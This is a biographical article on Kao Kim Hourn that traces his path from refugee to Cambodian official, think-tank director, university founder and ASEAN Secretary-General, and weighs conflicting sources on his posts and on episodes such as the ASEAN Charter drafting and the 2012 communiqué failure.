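# Kao Kim Hourn: from Cambodian foreign policy to ASEAN Secretary-General

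## Background: ASEAN, Cambodia and Kao's education

Kao Kim Hourn is a Cambodian political scientist and diplomat who has been Secretary-General of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) since January 2023. He is the 15th Secretary-General and the first from Cambodia, and his term runs to the end of 2027, according to *Baylor grad named secretary-general of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations*, an announcement from Baylor University, where he earned his first degree. The Secretary-General heads ASEAN's Secretariat in Jakarta and serves one five-year term. Before moving there, Kao ran a foreign policy think tank and founded a university in Phnom Penh, and spent about twenty years in the Cambodian government, mostly working on ASEAN.

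### What ASEAN is and how it decides

ASEAN began in Bangkok on 8 August 1967, when Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand signed its founding declaration. According to ASEAN, Brunei joined in 1984, Vietnam in 1995, Laos and Myanmar in July 1997, Cambodia on 30 April 1999 and Timor-Leste on 26 October 2025. All eleven Southeast Asian states are now members.

ASEAN is an organisation of governments and, unlike the European Union, has no parliament or commission that can make law for its members. Its legal basis is the *Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* (2007), a treaty that Kao helped to draft and that has been in force since 2008. Under the charter, presidents and prime ministers take the main decisions at twice-yearly summits. Councils of ministers for political and security matters, the economy, and social and cultural affairs work below the summit,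 with many committees of officials below them.

ASEAN decisions need consensus, meaning every member state must agree. At the ministerial meeting of July 1997, one of the foreign ministers explained the idea to two newcomers, Laos and Myanmar (ASEAN, 1997). The minister said that members ranged in population from 300,000 to 200 million, yet all had an equal say and none had a veto. No member has a formal veto like those of the five powers in the UN Security Council, but because everyone must agree, one determined objector can stop or delay a decision.

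Deciding by consensus is usually slow. The ASEAN summit also admits new members by consensus, and The Financial Express (2025) reported that Timor-Leste applied in 2011, got agreement in principle in November 2022 and joined three years later.

Non-interference, the principle that members stay out of one another's internal affairs, is in Article 2 of the Charter but is much older. The minister who spoke in 1997 argued that most members have large differences of race, religion and language at home, and that the group would soon break up if governments started commenting on how their neighbours handled these. The minister also credited the principle with thirty years in which no two members had fought each other, though Thailand and Cambodia have since done so. The principle leaves ASEAN with little to offer when a member's own government is the source of the trouble.

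A different member state chairs ASEAN each year. The chair hosts both summits, leads any emergency ones and supplies the ministers who preside over the three councils. Malaysia was chair in 2025, so Timor-Leste's leaders signed their accession in Kuala Lumpur. The chair cannot overrule other members, and every text needs every member's assent, but running the meetings gives the chair some influence over which texts come up for agreement.

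### Why Cambodia stood outside until 1999

Cambodia was in no condition to join ASEAN for most of the association's first 25 years. The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement that killed a large part of the population, ruled the country from 1975 to 1979. Vietnamese troops then drove them out, and the government that Vietnam installed in Phnom Penh spent the 1980s fighting a civil war against several resistance forces, including the Khmer Rouge.

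ASEAN's members opposed Cambodia's government in that war. Thailand, Singapore and the Philippines supported armed resistance to Phnom Penh during the 1980s, according to *Diplomatic pragmatism*, an account of ASEAN's Cambodian diplomacy by the peacebuilding organisation Conciliation Resources. So besides the chaos at home, Cambodia faced opposition from several governments whose consent it would need to join ASEAN.

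Peace agreements signed in Paris in 1991 changed this. A UN peacekeeping mission organised an election in 1993, which led to an awkward coalition with two prime ministers. Prince Norodom Ranariddh of the royalist party Funcinpec became first prime minister, and Hun Sen, who had led the Vietnamese-backed government, became second prime minister.

By 1997 ASEAN planned to admit Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar together, in time for its thirtieth anniversary. Its foreign ministers were worried about Cambodia's coalition government, and after a meeting on 31 May they sent Malaysia's foreign minister, Abdullah Badawi, to Phnom Penh. Cambodia's two prime ministers, Norodom Ranariddh and Hun Sen, gave assurances that the peace would hold. In early July Hun Sen's forces routed Ranariddh's, and on 10 July the ASEAN ministers met in Kuala Lumpur and postponed Cambodia's admission indefinitely.

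Hun Sen acted as if he did not mind. On the day of the decision, he said that Cambodia had survived outside ASEAN so far and would stay out if members meddled in one another's affairs (Lenaghan, 1997, *Asean says 'No'*). According to Conciliation Resources, when three ASEAN foreign ministers came to mediate nine days later, he told them to admit Cambodia by 23 July or forget about it for five or twenty years. Laos and Myanmar joined on 23 July without Cambodia.

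The ministers had reaffirmed the principle of non-interference in the same statement that deplored the use of force. In the speech that ASEAN published, the foreign minister tried to reconcile the two. He argued that ASEAN could not step in to put things right, but that the violent overthrow of an established government threatened the region's stability, and that the group's reputation would suffer if it kept quiet. Withholding membership was a mild measure and fairly consistent with that position, since ASEAN is entitled to decide whom it admits. By late August the members had stopped asking who was Cambodia's lawful first prime minister, and Malaysia's Abdullah declared that they would deal with whatever government was in power in Phnom Penh.

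ASEAN did maintain that Cambodia should hold an election before becoming a member. It also backed a UN decision to leave Cambodia's UN seat empty in the meantime. Cambodians voted on 26 July 1998, and a new government under Hun Sen took office on 30 November, according to ASEAN's *Member Countries*.

ASEAN's members agreed to admit Cambodia before they agreed on a date. The declaration with which ASEAN (1999) admitted Cambodia cites the members' unanimous agreement, which their leaders had reaffirmed at the Hanoi summit in December 1998. Cambodia had expected to join at that summit, but Thailand, Singapore and the Philippines insisted on political reforms first, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cambodia Joins Southeast Asian Bloc*. Vietnam, Hun Sen's old ally, pushed for entry. Cambodia's National Assembly approved a new senate in March 1999, and Hun Sen gave Ranariddh a role in government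 again. On 30 April, the ten foreign ministers gathered in Hanoi for the admission ceremony.

### Kao's schooling and degrees

Kao lived through the same events in his early life. Most of what is known about those years comes from a single interview, which Katherine Marshall conducted in Phnom Penh on 21 August 2009. The Berkley Center, a Georgetown University institute for the study of religion and world affairs, published it as *A Discussion with Dr. Kim Hourn Kao* (2009). Kao was by then a senior official and a university president, looking back over more than thirty years. Other biographies confirm his degrees, and Baylor confirms its own, but the account of his childhood, the camp and his high school years relies mainly on what he said.

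Kao was born in 1966 in the Koh Sotin district of Kampong Cham province, the son of a schoolteacher. He got very little schooling. War kept interrupting it even before the Khmer Rouge took power, when he was about nine. Teachers were in danger under the new regime, so his father gave up teaching and grew rice. For a time the family farmed outside the city of Battambang and often went hungry.

After the Khmer Rouge fell, the family moved through several provinces in search of food and safety and ended up in a refugee camp near the Thai border. Kao remembered spending several years there, but it cannot have been much more than three, because both Baylor and ASEAN-IPR, ASEAN's institute for peace and reconciliation, say he was 15 when he reached the United States. While at the camp, he bought goods on the Thai side of the border and cycled back across to sell them in Cambodia, and he was imprisoned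 for it more than once. The only studying he mentioned from the camp was practicing his reading with a Good News Bible that was available there.

The United States accepted the family's application, though Kao said he never learned why. They landed in Oakland, California, then joined friends in Texas, where his father died suddenly. The family settled in Herndon, Virginia, where Kao started high school at 16 with almost no basic education and no English. He finished in three years, in 1985.

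Media Ownership Monitor's profile, *Kao Kim Hourn*, says he started school in Texas instead. Kao's own account is more detailed and probably right. The profile also gives his age as 59 while he was still a minister in Phnom Penh, but he was born in 1966 and left that job in 2022, when he was at most 56.

Kao went from Virginia to Baylor University in Waco, Texas. Friends in Virginia had taken him to their Baptist church, and he looked most closely at Baptist colleges. He planned to become a doctor and nearly dropped out in his first year, but then found that political science interested him more. His interest was partly personal, because one of his brothers was living illegally in Thailand. Kao got fellow students to sign a petition for his brother, which eventually reached the US embassy there, and the brother was later able to come to the United States. Kao received his BA in Asian studies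 in 1989, and by then Southeast Asia was his main interest.

Kao went to Ohio University on a scholarship, led its Southeast Asian students' association, and in 1991 received two master's degrees, in political science and in international affairs. His account is inconsistent only about his doctorate, which took ten more years. He told Marshall that he went straight on to doctoral study at Ohio, but later in the same interview said that his doctoral work was in progress at the University of Hawaii. He received the doctorate, in political science, from Hawaii in 2001. ASEAN's *Biographies of the High Level Task Force* (2007), which covers the people who drafted the Charter, lists it with his three other degrees. He may have begun at one university and moved to the other, or he may have misspoken.

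### The return to Phnom Penh

Kao wanted to return to Cambodia, and the UN mission gave him a reason to go. The Asia Foundation, an American non-profit that funds development work in Asia, awarded him a grant to study the peacekeepers' activities, with a stipend and housing at its Phnom Penh office. He arrived on 1 January 1993, some months before the election the mission had come to run.

Kao was 26 and had two American master's degrees and fluent English. The Khmer Rouge had killed many educated Cambodians, so institutions had a use for his skills, and other work soon replaced his research. Within the year he was directing a new body, the Khmer International Relations Institute, while working at the Asia Foundation. In 1994 he moved to the Cambodian Institute for Cooperation and Peace (CICP), the think tank that later argued for Cambodia's entry into ASEAN.

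This explains why Kao's doctorate took so long, and it also affects how his thesis should be read. He worked on the thesis, about Cambodia's foreign policy and ASEAN, while running an institute that campaigned on the same question and, from 1996 to 1998, advising the foreign minister. Cambodia had been an ASEAN member for two years by the time the University of Hawaii awarded the degree. Kao took part in the events he was writing about, which gave him inside access but also a stake in how they were portrayed.

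### Posts and disputed dates

For posts that began before 2008, the table mostly follows the biography that ASEAN issued in 2007. The end dates in later years, the row on senior officials' meetings and the most recent posts come from ASEAN's current profile and from *School of Business*, a web page of the University of Cambodia, which Kao founded.

| Post | Dates |
|---|---|
| Director, Khmer International Relations Institute | 1993–1994 |
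| Executive Director, CICP | 1994–2004 |
| Adviser to the Minister of Foreign Affairs | 1996–1998 |
| Member, Supreme National Economic Council | 1999–2001, and again later |
| Adviser, Ministry of Foreign Affairs, ranking as an undersecretary of state | 2001–2004 |
| Cambodia's leader at ASEAN senior officials' meetings | 2001–2012 |
| President, University of Cambodia | 2003–October 2022 |
| Secretary of State, Ministry of Foreign Affairs (a senior post below the minister) | 2004–2013 |
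| Minister Delegate attached to the Prime Minister, for foreign affairs and ASEAN | September 2013–2022 |
| Secretary-General of ASEAN | January 2023–end of 2027 |

The sources disagree on three of these dates, including when Kao left his think tank, CICP. ASEAN's current profile gives his years there as 1993 to 2001, but the 2007 biography, the interview with Marshall and Media Ownership Monitor all have him at CICP until 2004. The most likely explanation is that the profile covers only the years before he entered government, which the curriculum vitae on ASEAN's website dates to August 2001. If so, he spent about three years heading a policy institute while advising the ministry whose policy it studied. The 2007 biography supports this, listing the two jobs side by side.

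The University of Cambodia and Media Ownership Monitor say Kao became Secretary of State in 2003, while ASEAN gave the year as 2004 in a 2007 biography and still does. The later date is safer because the 2007 biography was written while he held the post and lists him as an adviser in the same ministry until 2004.

The Supreme National Economic Council is a Cambodian government body that advises on economic policy. Kao's past appointments, as listed in 2007, included membership of the council with the rank of minister from 1999 to 2001. Media Ownership Monitor says he joined in 2010, and the curriculum vitae on ASEAN's website still describes him as a member. Two separate periods of membership would fit all three accounts, though no biography of him describes two.

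## The think tank and the university he built

Kao's first project in Phnom Penh was the Cambodia Public Accountability and Transparency project, which he started at the Khmer International Relations Institute, where he was director before CICP. It aimed to stop corruption while the new state was still taking shape. He told the Berkley Center in 2009 that of the many he approached, only the US aid agency USAID, the Asia Foundation and the American ambassador supported it. He handed the project to a colleague, Pok Than, who used it to found the Center for Social Development and later became a secretary of state for education. Kao moved to CICP, which already had the backing of a foreign minister and a German foundation.

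### Who founded CICP

Prince Norodom Sirivudh, a half-brother of King Sihanouk, has the best claim to be CICP's founder. He was Cambodia's foreign minister when it opened on 2 September 1994, and he chaired its board. *Sirivudh opens thinktank*, a Phnom Penh Post article that does not mention Kao, called the institute the prince's brainchild. Sirivudh's ministry provided the office space, and the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, provided the money. The history on CICP's website also credits the prince and the foundation.

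Kao has given two accounts of his part in starting CICP. In the 2009 interview he called it "the think tank that I created in 1994", but he also said that it existed only on paper until it recruited him as its first member of staff, and that they then rented a room and got a fax machine. He repeated the second account in *Remarks of H.E. Dr. Kao Kim Hourn, Secretary-General of ASEAN* (2026), a speech at the institute's anniversary dinner on 1 June, saying it had recruited him to take it "from paper into reality". He also thanked Sirivudh and other early board members for giving it direction.

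The second version fits the newspaper report and the institute's history, so Kao is better described as CICP's first executive director than as its founder. He may have been the "first member of staff" only in the sense of being the first paid employee, because a coordinator named Suy Mong Leang was already speaking for the institute at its opening.

CICP describes itself as independent, neutral and non-partisan. It was roughly non-partisan in 1994, when its board included members of both governing parties, the royalist Funcinpec and Hun Sen's Cambodian People's Party, and Leang hoped to add someone from a third party. Its independence is harder to believe, because the institute was supposed to advise the foreign ministry, worked from the ministry's premises, and had the minister as its chairman.

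### What the institute did

Leang said CICP would follow the model of the strategic studies institutes in ASEAN countries. Governments in the region use such institutes for track-two diplomacy, in which scholars and unofficial experts from different states discuss questions their governments may take up later. Officials often attend in a private capacity and can try out an idea without committing anyone to it. CICP joined two networks of this kind: ASEAN-ISIS, which links the region's strategic institutes, and the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia-Pacific, which also includes countries outside Southeast Asia.

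At home, the institute held lectures, workshops and conferences on subjects such as regional trade and national defence, according to a summary by EDGE Funders, a network of grant-makers. It also trained Cambodian officials in negotiation, economics and international relations, and studied how ASEAN membership would affect the country. Kao said the institute was partly inspired by Moral Re-Armament, a spiritual movement then active in Cambodia. He recalled a week-long programme on purifying and restoring values, and said some of his colleagues laughed but took part.

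Cambodia needed the training because ASEAN held about 300 meetings a year in 1995, and the country had to find people who could follow them in English. Om Radsady, who chaired the foreign affairs committee in parliament and sat on CICP's board, told the Phnom Penh Post that preparing people to attend and contribute was harder than finding the membership fee.

CICP also published books and papers, many of them by people in or near the government. ASEAN Watch's Thai-language list of CICP publications (2012) starts in 1995 with a study of democracy in Cambodia by Aun Porn Moniroth. It also includes a work on Cambodia's economy in the ASEAN context by Aun and Keat Chhon, another member of the board, and names Kao as co-author of *Peace from the Heart* (1996). A report by the Konrad Adenauer Stiftung, another German political foundation, describes CICP as one of the institutes that began to fill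 Cambodia's data gaps after 1993.

CICP promises balanced research and open debate in its mission statement. Kao was franker in 2026, when he said that the institute had organised hundreds of meetings, seminars and conferences "to promote and sell ASEAN to the people of Cambodia". An institute can do both research and advocacy, but CICP already favoured joining ASEAN when it produced its work on the subject in the 1990s.

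CICP still brings officials and scholars together. *The Phnom Penh Strategic Dialogue* (CICP, 2026) records a two-day meeting in June 2026 on ASEAN and regional order, at which Kao spoke.

### The argument over joining ASEAN

Cambodia became an official observer at ASEAN in July 1995, at a ceremony in Brunei. Kao told the Phnom Penh Post that this first step would "forever change the course of Cambodian foreign policy". Sihanouk had turned down an offer of membership when ASEAN was founded, and Cambodia had remained outside the group ever since.

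Other Cambodians were more careful. Om Radsady compared a hasty entry to joining an exclusive golf club without knowing how to play. Prince Ranariddh, then first prime minister, wanted Cambodia to use its time as an observer to learn the rules, since it could not undo membership later. Another concern was the cost, which the newspaper put at $2 million in the first year and $1 million a year after that.

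Sorpong Peou of the Canada-ASEAN Center in Singapore had a different concern, that membership could be a burden in the short term. Members of the ASEAN Free Trade Area had to lower their tariffs and open their markets to one another, and Cambodia had so little industry that it might struggle to compete. But he thought Cambodia would do worse in the long run if it relied on China or the United States without a regional organisation to protect it. None of these people opposed joining, and any disagreement with Kao was about how soon the country would be ready.

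Fighting in July 1997 led ASEAN to postpone Cambodia's entry, and the country no longer controlled when it would join. A Southeast Asian diplomat in Phnom Penh told Lenaghan that ASEAN had agreed to admit Cambodia on the basis of letters from both prime ministers, and hinted that it still wanted this. At the same time, the United States, which had given just over $40 million in 1996, suspended its aid for 30 days, and Japan announced that it would suspend a programme worth about $70 million.

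Hun Sen objected to ASEAN's mediation for months. In January 1998 he said that ASEAN's members could teach Cambodia about economics but must not teach it about democracy and human rights. But he needed an election that other governments would accept, and foreign money to hold it. According to Conciliation Resources, this gave donor countries influence in the dispute that ASEAN alone had lacked.

After the election of July 1998, ASEAN's members added conditions for admitting Cambodia. They wanted a coalition government and, once the parties had agreed on one, they wanted the new senate in place as well. Indonesia's foreign minister, Ali Alatas, complained that ASEAN had never judged how the governments of Vietnam, Laos or Myanmar worked before admitting them. The delay was particularly awkward for Kao because he was advising the foreign minister of a government that ASEAN was keeping out,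 while his institute was telling Cambodians why ASEAN was good for them.

### What Kao predicted in 1999

*Cambodia's ASEAN Gamble* (Kyne, 1999) described the hopes and fears of three people on the day Cambodia joined. Kao spoke in favour of membership. Toshiyasu Kato, a research fellow at the development institute CDRI in Phnom Penh, was also in favour but worried about the cost. Sam Rainsy, a former finance minister who led the opposition party named after him, supported joining in principle but expected it to go badly.

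Kao's first argument was that ASEAN's good name would help Cambodia shed its association abroad with genocide, Pol Pot and hostage-taking. Kato agreed that membership would help to show outsiders that the civil war was over. This prediction held up fairly well, at least among governments. Three years later Cambodia chaired ASEAN for the first time and prepared to host the leaders of China, Japan, South Korea and India. Kao called this "a show of confidence by those governments in this country" in Cambodia Daily's *Asean Chairmanship Reflects Govt Aspirations*. The chair rotates, though, so Cambodia would have had its turn anyway.

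He was vaguer about the economy. He expected more investment from ASEAN countries and more tourists, but conceded that most of the benefits were intangible and couldn't be measured in dollars. Kato identified a definite cost. The free trade area would limit tariffs to 5%, so the Cambodian government, already short of revenue, would collect less at the border. Kato urged the government to tax more widely and reform the civil service to make up for the loss.

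Rainsy doubted that ordinary Cambodians would gain from the investment Kao was hoping for. He said that companies from ASEAN countries already treated Cambodia as a source of cheap labour, with all the abuses that involved, and that their businessmen came for the sex trade. He expected membership to make this worse. Stronger members would buy raw materials cheaply and sell back manufactured goods, he argued, until Cambodia, once a French colony, became a Malaysian one. He had reason to name Malaysia, which by the mid-1990s was already Cambodia's largest foreign investor, with more than $109 million in the country. That investment had come without membership, which weakens Kao's case a little. Kato thought Rainsy's fear of domination went too far. He said a small member could use ASEAN's procedure for settling trade disputes against a large one, although there might still be power struggles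 "under the table".

Kao said that once Cambodia joined ASEAN, its neighbours would no longer be able to shelter Cambodian armed groups along the border, as they had for forty years. This mattered a great deal in Cambodia, where resistance forces had fought the government from bases along the Thai border throughout the 1980s and Ranariddh's last troops had held out at O'Smach, on the same border, in 1997. Guerrilla war did not return after Cambodia joined in 1999, but membership was probably only part of the reason, because the Khmer Rouge had already collapsed. Kao's prediction covered only armed groups, so it did not extend to the later fighting between the Cambodian and Thai armies.

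Kao and Rainsy disagreed most about how membership would affect Cambodia's domestic politics. Kao called it "a catalyst for the stability" of Cambodian politics. He pointed to the Bali Treaty of 1976, in which ASEAN's members had agreed on norms for the use of force that he said applied between states and, to some extent, inside them. Rainsy thought membership would have the opposite effect. He argued that Vietnam, Laos and Myanmar wanted Cambodia to join because they expected another government like their own to help them defend non-interference, and that all of them could then use ASEAN as a shield while they violated human rights.

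Rainsy had the stronger argument. The Bali Treaty is mainly about how states treat one another, and non-interference is one of its principles, so it gives members very little to use against a government that acts against its own opponents. ASEAN could press Cambodia to hold an election and share power during the delay of 1997 to 1999 because Cambodia was still outside and wanted to join. ASEAN lost that leverage when Cambodia became a member on 30 April 1999, so the delay does little to support Kao's argument.

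### His books on ASEAN

Kao addressed this problem in *ASEAN's Non-Interference Policy: Principles Under Pressure?*, a collection he edited with Jeffrey Kaplan around the same time. The title's question was timely because ASEAN had just spent almost two years setting terms for how Cambodia should govern itself while reaffirming that it did not interfere.

His best-known book is *Cambodia's Foreign Policy and ASEAN* (2002), on the same subject as his doctoral thesis. Its subtitle, *From Nonalignment to Engagement*, describes the change he had argued for since 1995, from Sihanouk's policy of standing apart to membership of a regional group. CICP published it with the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung while Kao was still running the institute, so the book warrants the same caution as the thesis.

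### The University of Cambodia

Kao was still running CICP when he opened a private university in 2003. Shortly before it opened, he described his plans in Cambodia Daily's *University to Open in April*. The university would occupy a former hotel near the Independence Monument in Phnom Penh, with 14 classrooms, 100 computers and a library of 20,000 books. Private donors had given $500,000 to set it up. The trustees were considering fees of $450 a year for eight classes, with scholarships for poor students and a free place for the top graduate of every high school in the country.

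Much of the university's design was American, including the two-year associate's degrees, the board of trustees and the college newspaper. Kao said that Cambodian higher education lacked a culture of research, and he wanted students who could publish in both English and Khmer. They had to pass an English test to get in and then take four semesters of English. He also wanted graduates to look for work across the region, not only in Cambodia. CICP had been doing something similar for officials, and the university offered it to anyone who could pay the fees or win a scholarship.

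Kao again had a partner with ideas of his own, the Japanese philanthropist Haruhisa Handa, who became the university's chancellor. In 2009 Kao described him as a close associate in developing it. Accounts of who founded the university differ slightly, as they do for CICP. The newspaper named only Kao, as does his curriculum vitae on ASEAN's website, while University of Cambodia's *H.E. Dr. Haruhisa Handa* calls Kao a co-founder. Kao's claim is much stronger here than at CICP, because he announced the plans himself and was president from the start.

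Handa also inspired the Asia Faiths Development Dialogue, a forum based at the university with Kao as its executive director. It tried to bring religious leaders into development work, and by 2009 it had held two meetings in Phnom Penh for leaders of different faiths.

The university grew well beyond the old hotel. Its later main building has at least ten floors, and *The University of Cambodia*, a page on the global ranking website uniRank, lists enrolment at 4,000 to 4,999 students, which gives only a rough idea of its size.

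The University of Cambodia names schools and rooms after countries, companies and prominent people. It named its business school after Tony Fernandes, the chief executive of the airline AirAsia, and rooms on the tenth floor after ASEAN's member states. Its school of government and international relations is called the Techo Sen School, after Hun Sen, then prime minister. Kao chaired that school and presided over the university. In the University of Cambodia's *Techo Sen School of Government and International Relations*, he said he wanted its graduates to learn diplomacy, management and ethical values "through dialogue and discourse".

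### SEATV

Kao and a business partner moved into broadcasting in 2007, when their company launched a radio station on FM 106. At the time, they were negotiating with a Japanese investor to finance a network of television and radio stations, according to Media Ownership Monitor, which traces who owns Cambodia's media. In 2009 Kao filed a complaint against the partner for breach of trust. The television channel, SEATV, followed in 2010.

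Kao was president of both SEATV and the university, and the company put the station in a new building on the site of the planned campus. The University of Cambodia (2010) presented the channel as part of Handa's vision of using the media to promote education and train people throughout the country. Media Ownership Monitor's *New Players* describes it as closer to an ordinary commercial station, with drama series, concerts, sport and news. Indian series at peak time drew about half of its viewers. The station reached 20 provinces by 2015 but had only 2% of the national audience. Kao's wife, Khem Rany, held the licence.

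### Running a university from inside the government

Kao held government posts throughout his time as university president, first as an adviser and then as a Secretary of State and a minister. The university openly listed his ministerial post beside his titles there, and in 2009 he discussed all his roles in one interview with the Berkley Center. Media Ownership Monitor records his office, his business dealings and his wife's licence, but does not accuse him of using one to help another.

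Kao still had a conflict of interest, because the university needed recognition from the education ministry, and the channel needed a broadcasting licence, from a government in which he served. The Techo Sen School, a school of government, was named after the prime minister, Hun Sen, and chaired by a member of his government. That made it a difficult place to teach students to criticise how he governed, even if the university honoured many other people too.

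Kao gave up the presidency in October 2022, shortly before he moved to Jakarta. He has kept his seat on CICP's board while serving as Secretary-General, though he said at the anniversary dinner in 2026 that he had not been back to the institute for quite a long time.

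## In Cambodia's government, 2001–2022

When Kao became an adviser at the foreign ministry in 2001, he also began leading Cambodia's delegation at ASEAN's senior officials' meetings. At these meetings, senior diplomats from each member's foreign ministry agree on what wording they can and leave the rest to their ministers. Kao was therefore already negotiating for the government, though his title remained adviser for three more years.

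He became Secretary of State in 2004, working on ASEAN, and served two terms. Leaked US embassy cables describe some of this work. In a January 2008 cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*, a visiting American official wanted Cambodia to press Myanmar's military rulers, and Kao suggested that Cambodia could be a model for Myanmar because it had emerged from its own war. In June 2009 he told the embassy that Cambodia favoured a strong ASEAN statement on North Korea, according to WikiLeaks' *Cambodia Supportive of Strong ASEAN Statement on UNSCR 1874* (2009). That September, according to another cable on Scoop, he said that relations between the United States and ASEAN should not be "held hostage to a single country", meaning Myanmar, and that engagement was the best way to improve human rights there.

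In these conversations Kao was explaining and defending a policy. The drafting of the ASEAN Charter and Cambodia's year as chair in 2012 are better evidence of how much he also shaped it.

### Drafting the ASEAN Charter

ASEAN's leaders decided in 2005 to prepare a charter and asked an Eminent Persons Group, with one senior figure from each member state, for recommendations. According to HURIGHTS OSAKA's *ASEAN human rights body* (2007), they endorsed the group's report at their summit in Cebu and agreed that a High Level Task Force should start drafting. Kao was Cambodia's member of the task force. Thai PBS World's *Incoming ASEAN chief faces new challenges* calls him an Eminent Person, but the Eminent Persons Group on the ASEAN Charter (2007) listed Aun Porn Moniroth, one of CICP's early authors, as its Cambodian member.

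Leng (2011) explained in *Is ASEAN Relevant to the Political Need of Its Members?* that the eminent persons had been fairly bold. They wanted to keep consensus for sensitive decisions but allow a vote when consensus failed. They also wanted the Secretariat to monitor whether members kept their agreements, and ASEAN's leaders to have the power to suspend the rights of a member that ignored a ruling in a dispute. They were more hesitant about human rights, calling a regional mechanism a worthy idea that needed more thought.

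The idea of voting as a fallback came from ASEAN-ISIS, a network that included Kao's institute, CICP. Kao sat on the task force that considered the proposal and dropped it. Article 20 of the Charter keeps consensus and adds only that, if consensus fails, the summit may choose how to decide. Leng pointed out that the article does not specify a method for making that choice, so the leaders would presumably need consensus for that as well.

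The Charter provides for no sanctions either. Under Article 27, a state harmed by another member's failure to comply with a dispute ruling may take the matter to the summit, where the offender also has a seat. Leng doubted that the leaders could ever agree on a punishment. In September 2007 Myanmar's junta put down protests led by Buddhist monks, and two months later ASEAN's leaders could not keep its government out of the summit where they adopted the Charter.

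The drafters probably had little choice about sanctions. WikiLeaks' *cable 07MANILA1198* (2007), which American diplomats in Manila sent during the drafting, reported that the text would not provide for expulsion or sanctions because the leaders had not endorsed that recommendation. The question may not have been fully settled, because Dawn's *Asean still at odds on rights, charter* reported at the end of July that members still disagreed about how to deal with a government that broke the rules. By November, the Burmese news organisation DVB was reporting that the final draft mentioned neither suspension nor expulsion.

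Cambodia's position is clearest on human rights. The Philippines wanted a regional commission with some power of enforcement. Myanmar at first opposed any such body, and Cambodia, Laos and Vietnam tried to delay it, according to JURIST's *ASEAN leaders adopt criticized charter, establish human rights body* (2007). Article 14 of the charter creates a human rights body, but advocates complained that it would have no authority to punish anyone. Kao told the Americans in January 2008 that Hun Sen had settled Cambodia's position in late 2006, and that the country supported national human rights bodies. The task force had not started drafting then, so on this question at least, Kao was carrying out an instruction.

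In an interview for the tenth anniversary of Cambodia's ASEAN membership, published in *ASEAN Membership for Cambodia a National Success Story* (Soy, 2009), Kao said that because he had been present at the inception of the ASEAN Charter, ASEAN now worked from directives with "a distinct Cambodian imprint". The Thai columnist Chongkittavorn (2009) gave this some support, writing that the newer members, Vietnam, Laos, Cambodia and Myanmar, led the debates during the drafting and eventually shaped the text. But these four governments had similar interests and pushed in the same direction, so it is hard to say how much of the result was Cambodia's doing, let alone Kao's.

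Kao also contributed a chapter, "A personal reflection", to *The making of the ASEAN Charter*, a book by the people who worked on the Charter, edited by Koh, Manalo and Woon (2009). His title is milder than those of two other chapters, "Facing unfair criticisms" and "In defence of the ASEAN Charter".

He defended the Charter by telling Xinhua (2009) that it gave ASEAN's members their first legally binding framework for pursuing common goals and tackling problems. This addressed a real weakness, because ASEAN had until then relied on good faith, and according to Chongkittavorn, members had ratified or implemented only 30% of its more than 220 agreements. But the Charter still depended heavily on good faith because it had no penalties.

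Kao told the Americans that Cambodia expected to be the second or third country to ratify, but it was the sixth, according to Xinhua (2008).

### The border dispute with Thailand

By then Kao was also dealing with a dispute over the land around Preah Vihear, an ancient temple that the International Court of Justice had awarded to Cambodia in 1962. UNESCO made it a World Heritage site on 7 July 2008, both armies sent troops to the area, and Cambodia wrote to the UN Security Council on 18 July. Four days later ASEAN's foreign ministers discussed setting up a contact group to help. According to Yeo (2008), in *Statement by Minister for Foreign Affairs George Yeo*, several liked the idea, but the general preference was for the two countries to keep talking to each other. The armies clashed twice that October. Kao told Soy in 2009 that he had been in Singapore, then ASEAN's chair, when Cambodia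 explored using ASEAN as a moderator. He now called the dispute bilateral and wanted the two sides to settle it within the framework of the Charter. His minister, Hor Namhong, still wanted to involve ASEAN. That October he asked to discuss the border at its summit in Thailand, but the Thais again preferred bilateral talks, according to The Cambodia Daily's *Minister Asks Thais To Discuss P Vihear Dispute at Asean Meet*. Fighting broke out again in 2011, and Cambodia went back to the court.

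### The July meeting of 2012

Kao had told Soy that he looked forward to "a great year of diplomatic successes" when Cambodia took the chair in 2012. Instead the country spent much of the year quarrelling with other members about the South China Sea. China claims most of the sea, and its claims overlap with those of the Philippines, Vietnam, Malaysia and Brunei. In April 2012 Chinese and Philippine ships began a standoff at Scarborough Shoal, a reef that both countries claim.

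The Philippines also wanted ASEAN to agree a code of conduct with China, to replace a non-binding declaration from 2002. Much of what is known about the private talks comes from *ASEAN'S Code of Conduct in the South China Sea* by Thayer (2012), who obtained internal documents from confidential sources. At the April summit in Phnom Penh, Cambodia wanted to bring China into the discussions while ASEAN was still working on its draft. The Philippines and Vietnam objected strongly, and the members settled on drafting without China while the chair communicated with it.

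The foreign ministers met on 9 July. Kao told reporters that they had adopted the "key elements" of a code and senior officials would now discuss it with China. This was accurate, although the other members had heavily cut the original Philippine draft. Within days, China seemed less willing to start talks.

The ministers' joint communiqué caused far more trouble. Hor Namhong had asked the ministers of Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Vietnam to draft it, and their text had 132 paragraphs covering all of ASEAN's business. The dispute was about paragraph 16. The Philippines wanted it to mention Scarborough Shoal. Vietnam wanted it to mention exclusive economic zones (the waters off a country's coast where it has the rights to fish and oil) because a Chinese state company had just invited bids for oil blocks inside Vietnam's zone.

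Hor Namhong spoke last of the ten ministers and said there was no consensus. He argued that ASEAN had never named the Spratly or Paracel islands in its talks with China, so it should not name the shoal now. He also said that the ministers were "not a tribunal" and that if they could not agree on a text, there should be none. Indonesia suggested writing "affected shoal" and Malaysia suggested "disputed area". Hor Namhong accepted "disputed area", but Vietnam's minister, Pham Binh Minh, objected that the phrase would wrongly imply that his country's economic zone was in dispute.

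The talks went on until the morning of 13 July. Indonesia and Singapore got the Philippines and Vietnam to accept a compromise, but Hor Namhong rejected it and walked out of the last meeting. It was the first time in 45 annual meetings that ASEAN's foreign ministers did not issue a communiqué.

Kao was Cambodia's spokesman that week. Bloomberg's *ASEAN fails to reach consensus* (2012) reports that, as most of the ministers were leaving, he told reporters it was an "unfair accusation" to say China had put Cambodia under pressure. He said that discussions were continuing and that consensus was hard to reach once members got into specific issues. In the same report, Sihasak Phuangketkeow, the top official at Thailand's foreign ministry, said Cambodia had rejected a compromise among the other nine members. Kao was right about how consensus works, but he did not mention that Cambodia was withholding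 it.

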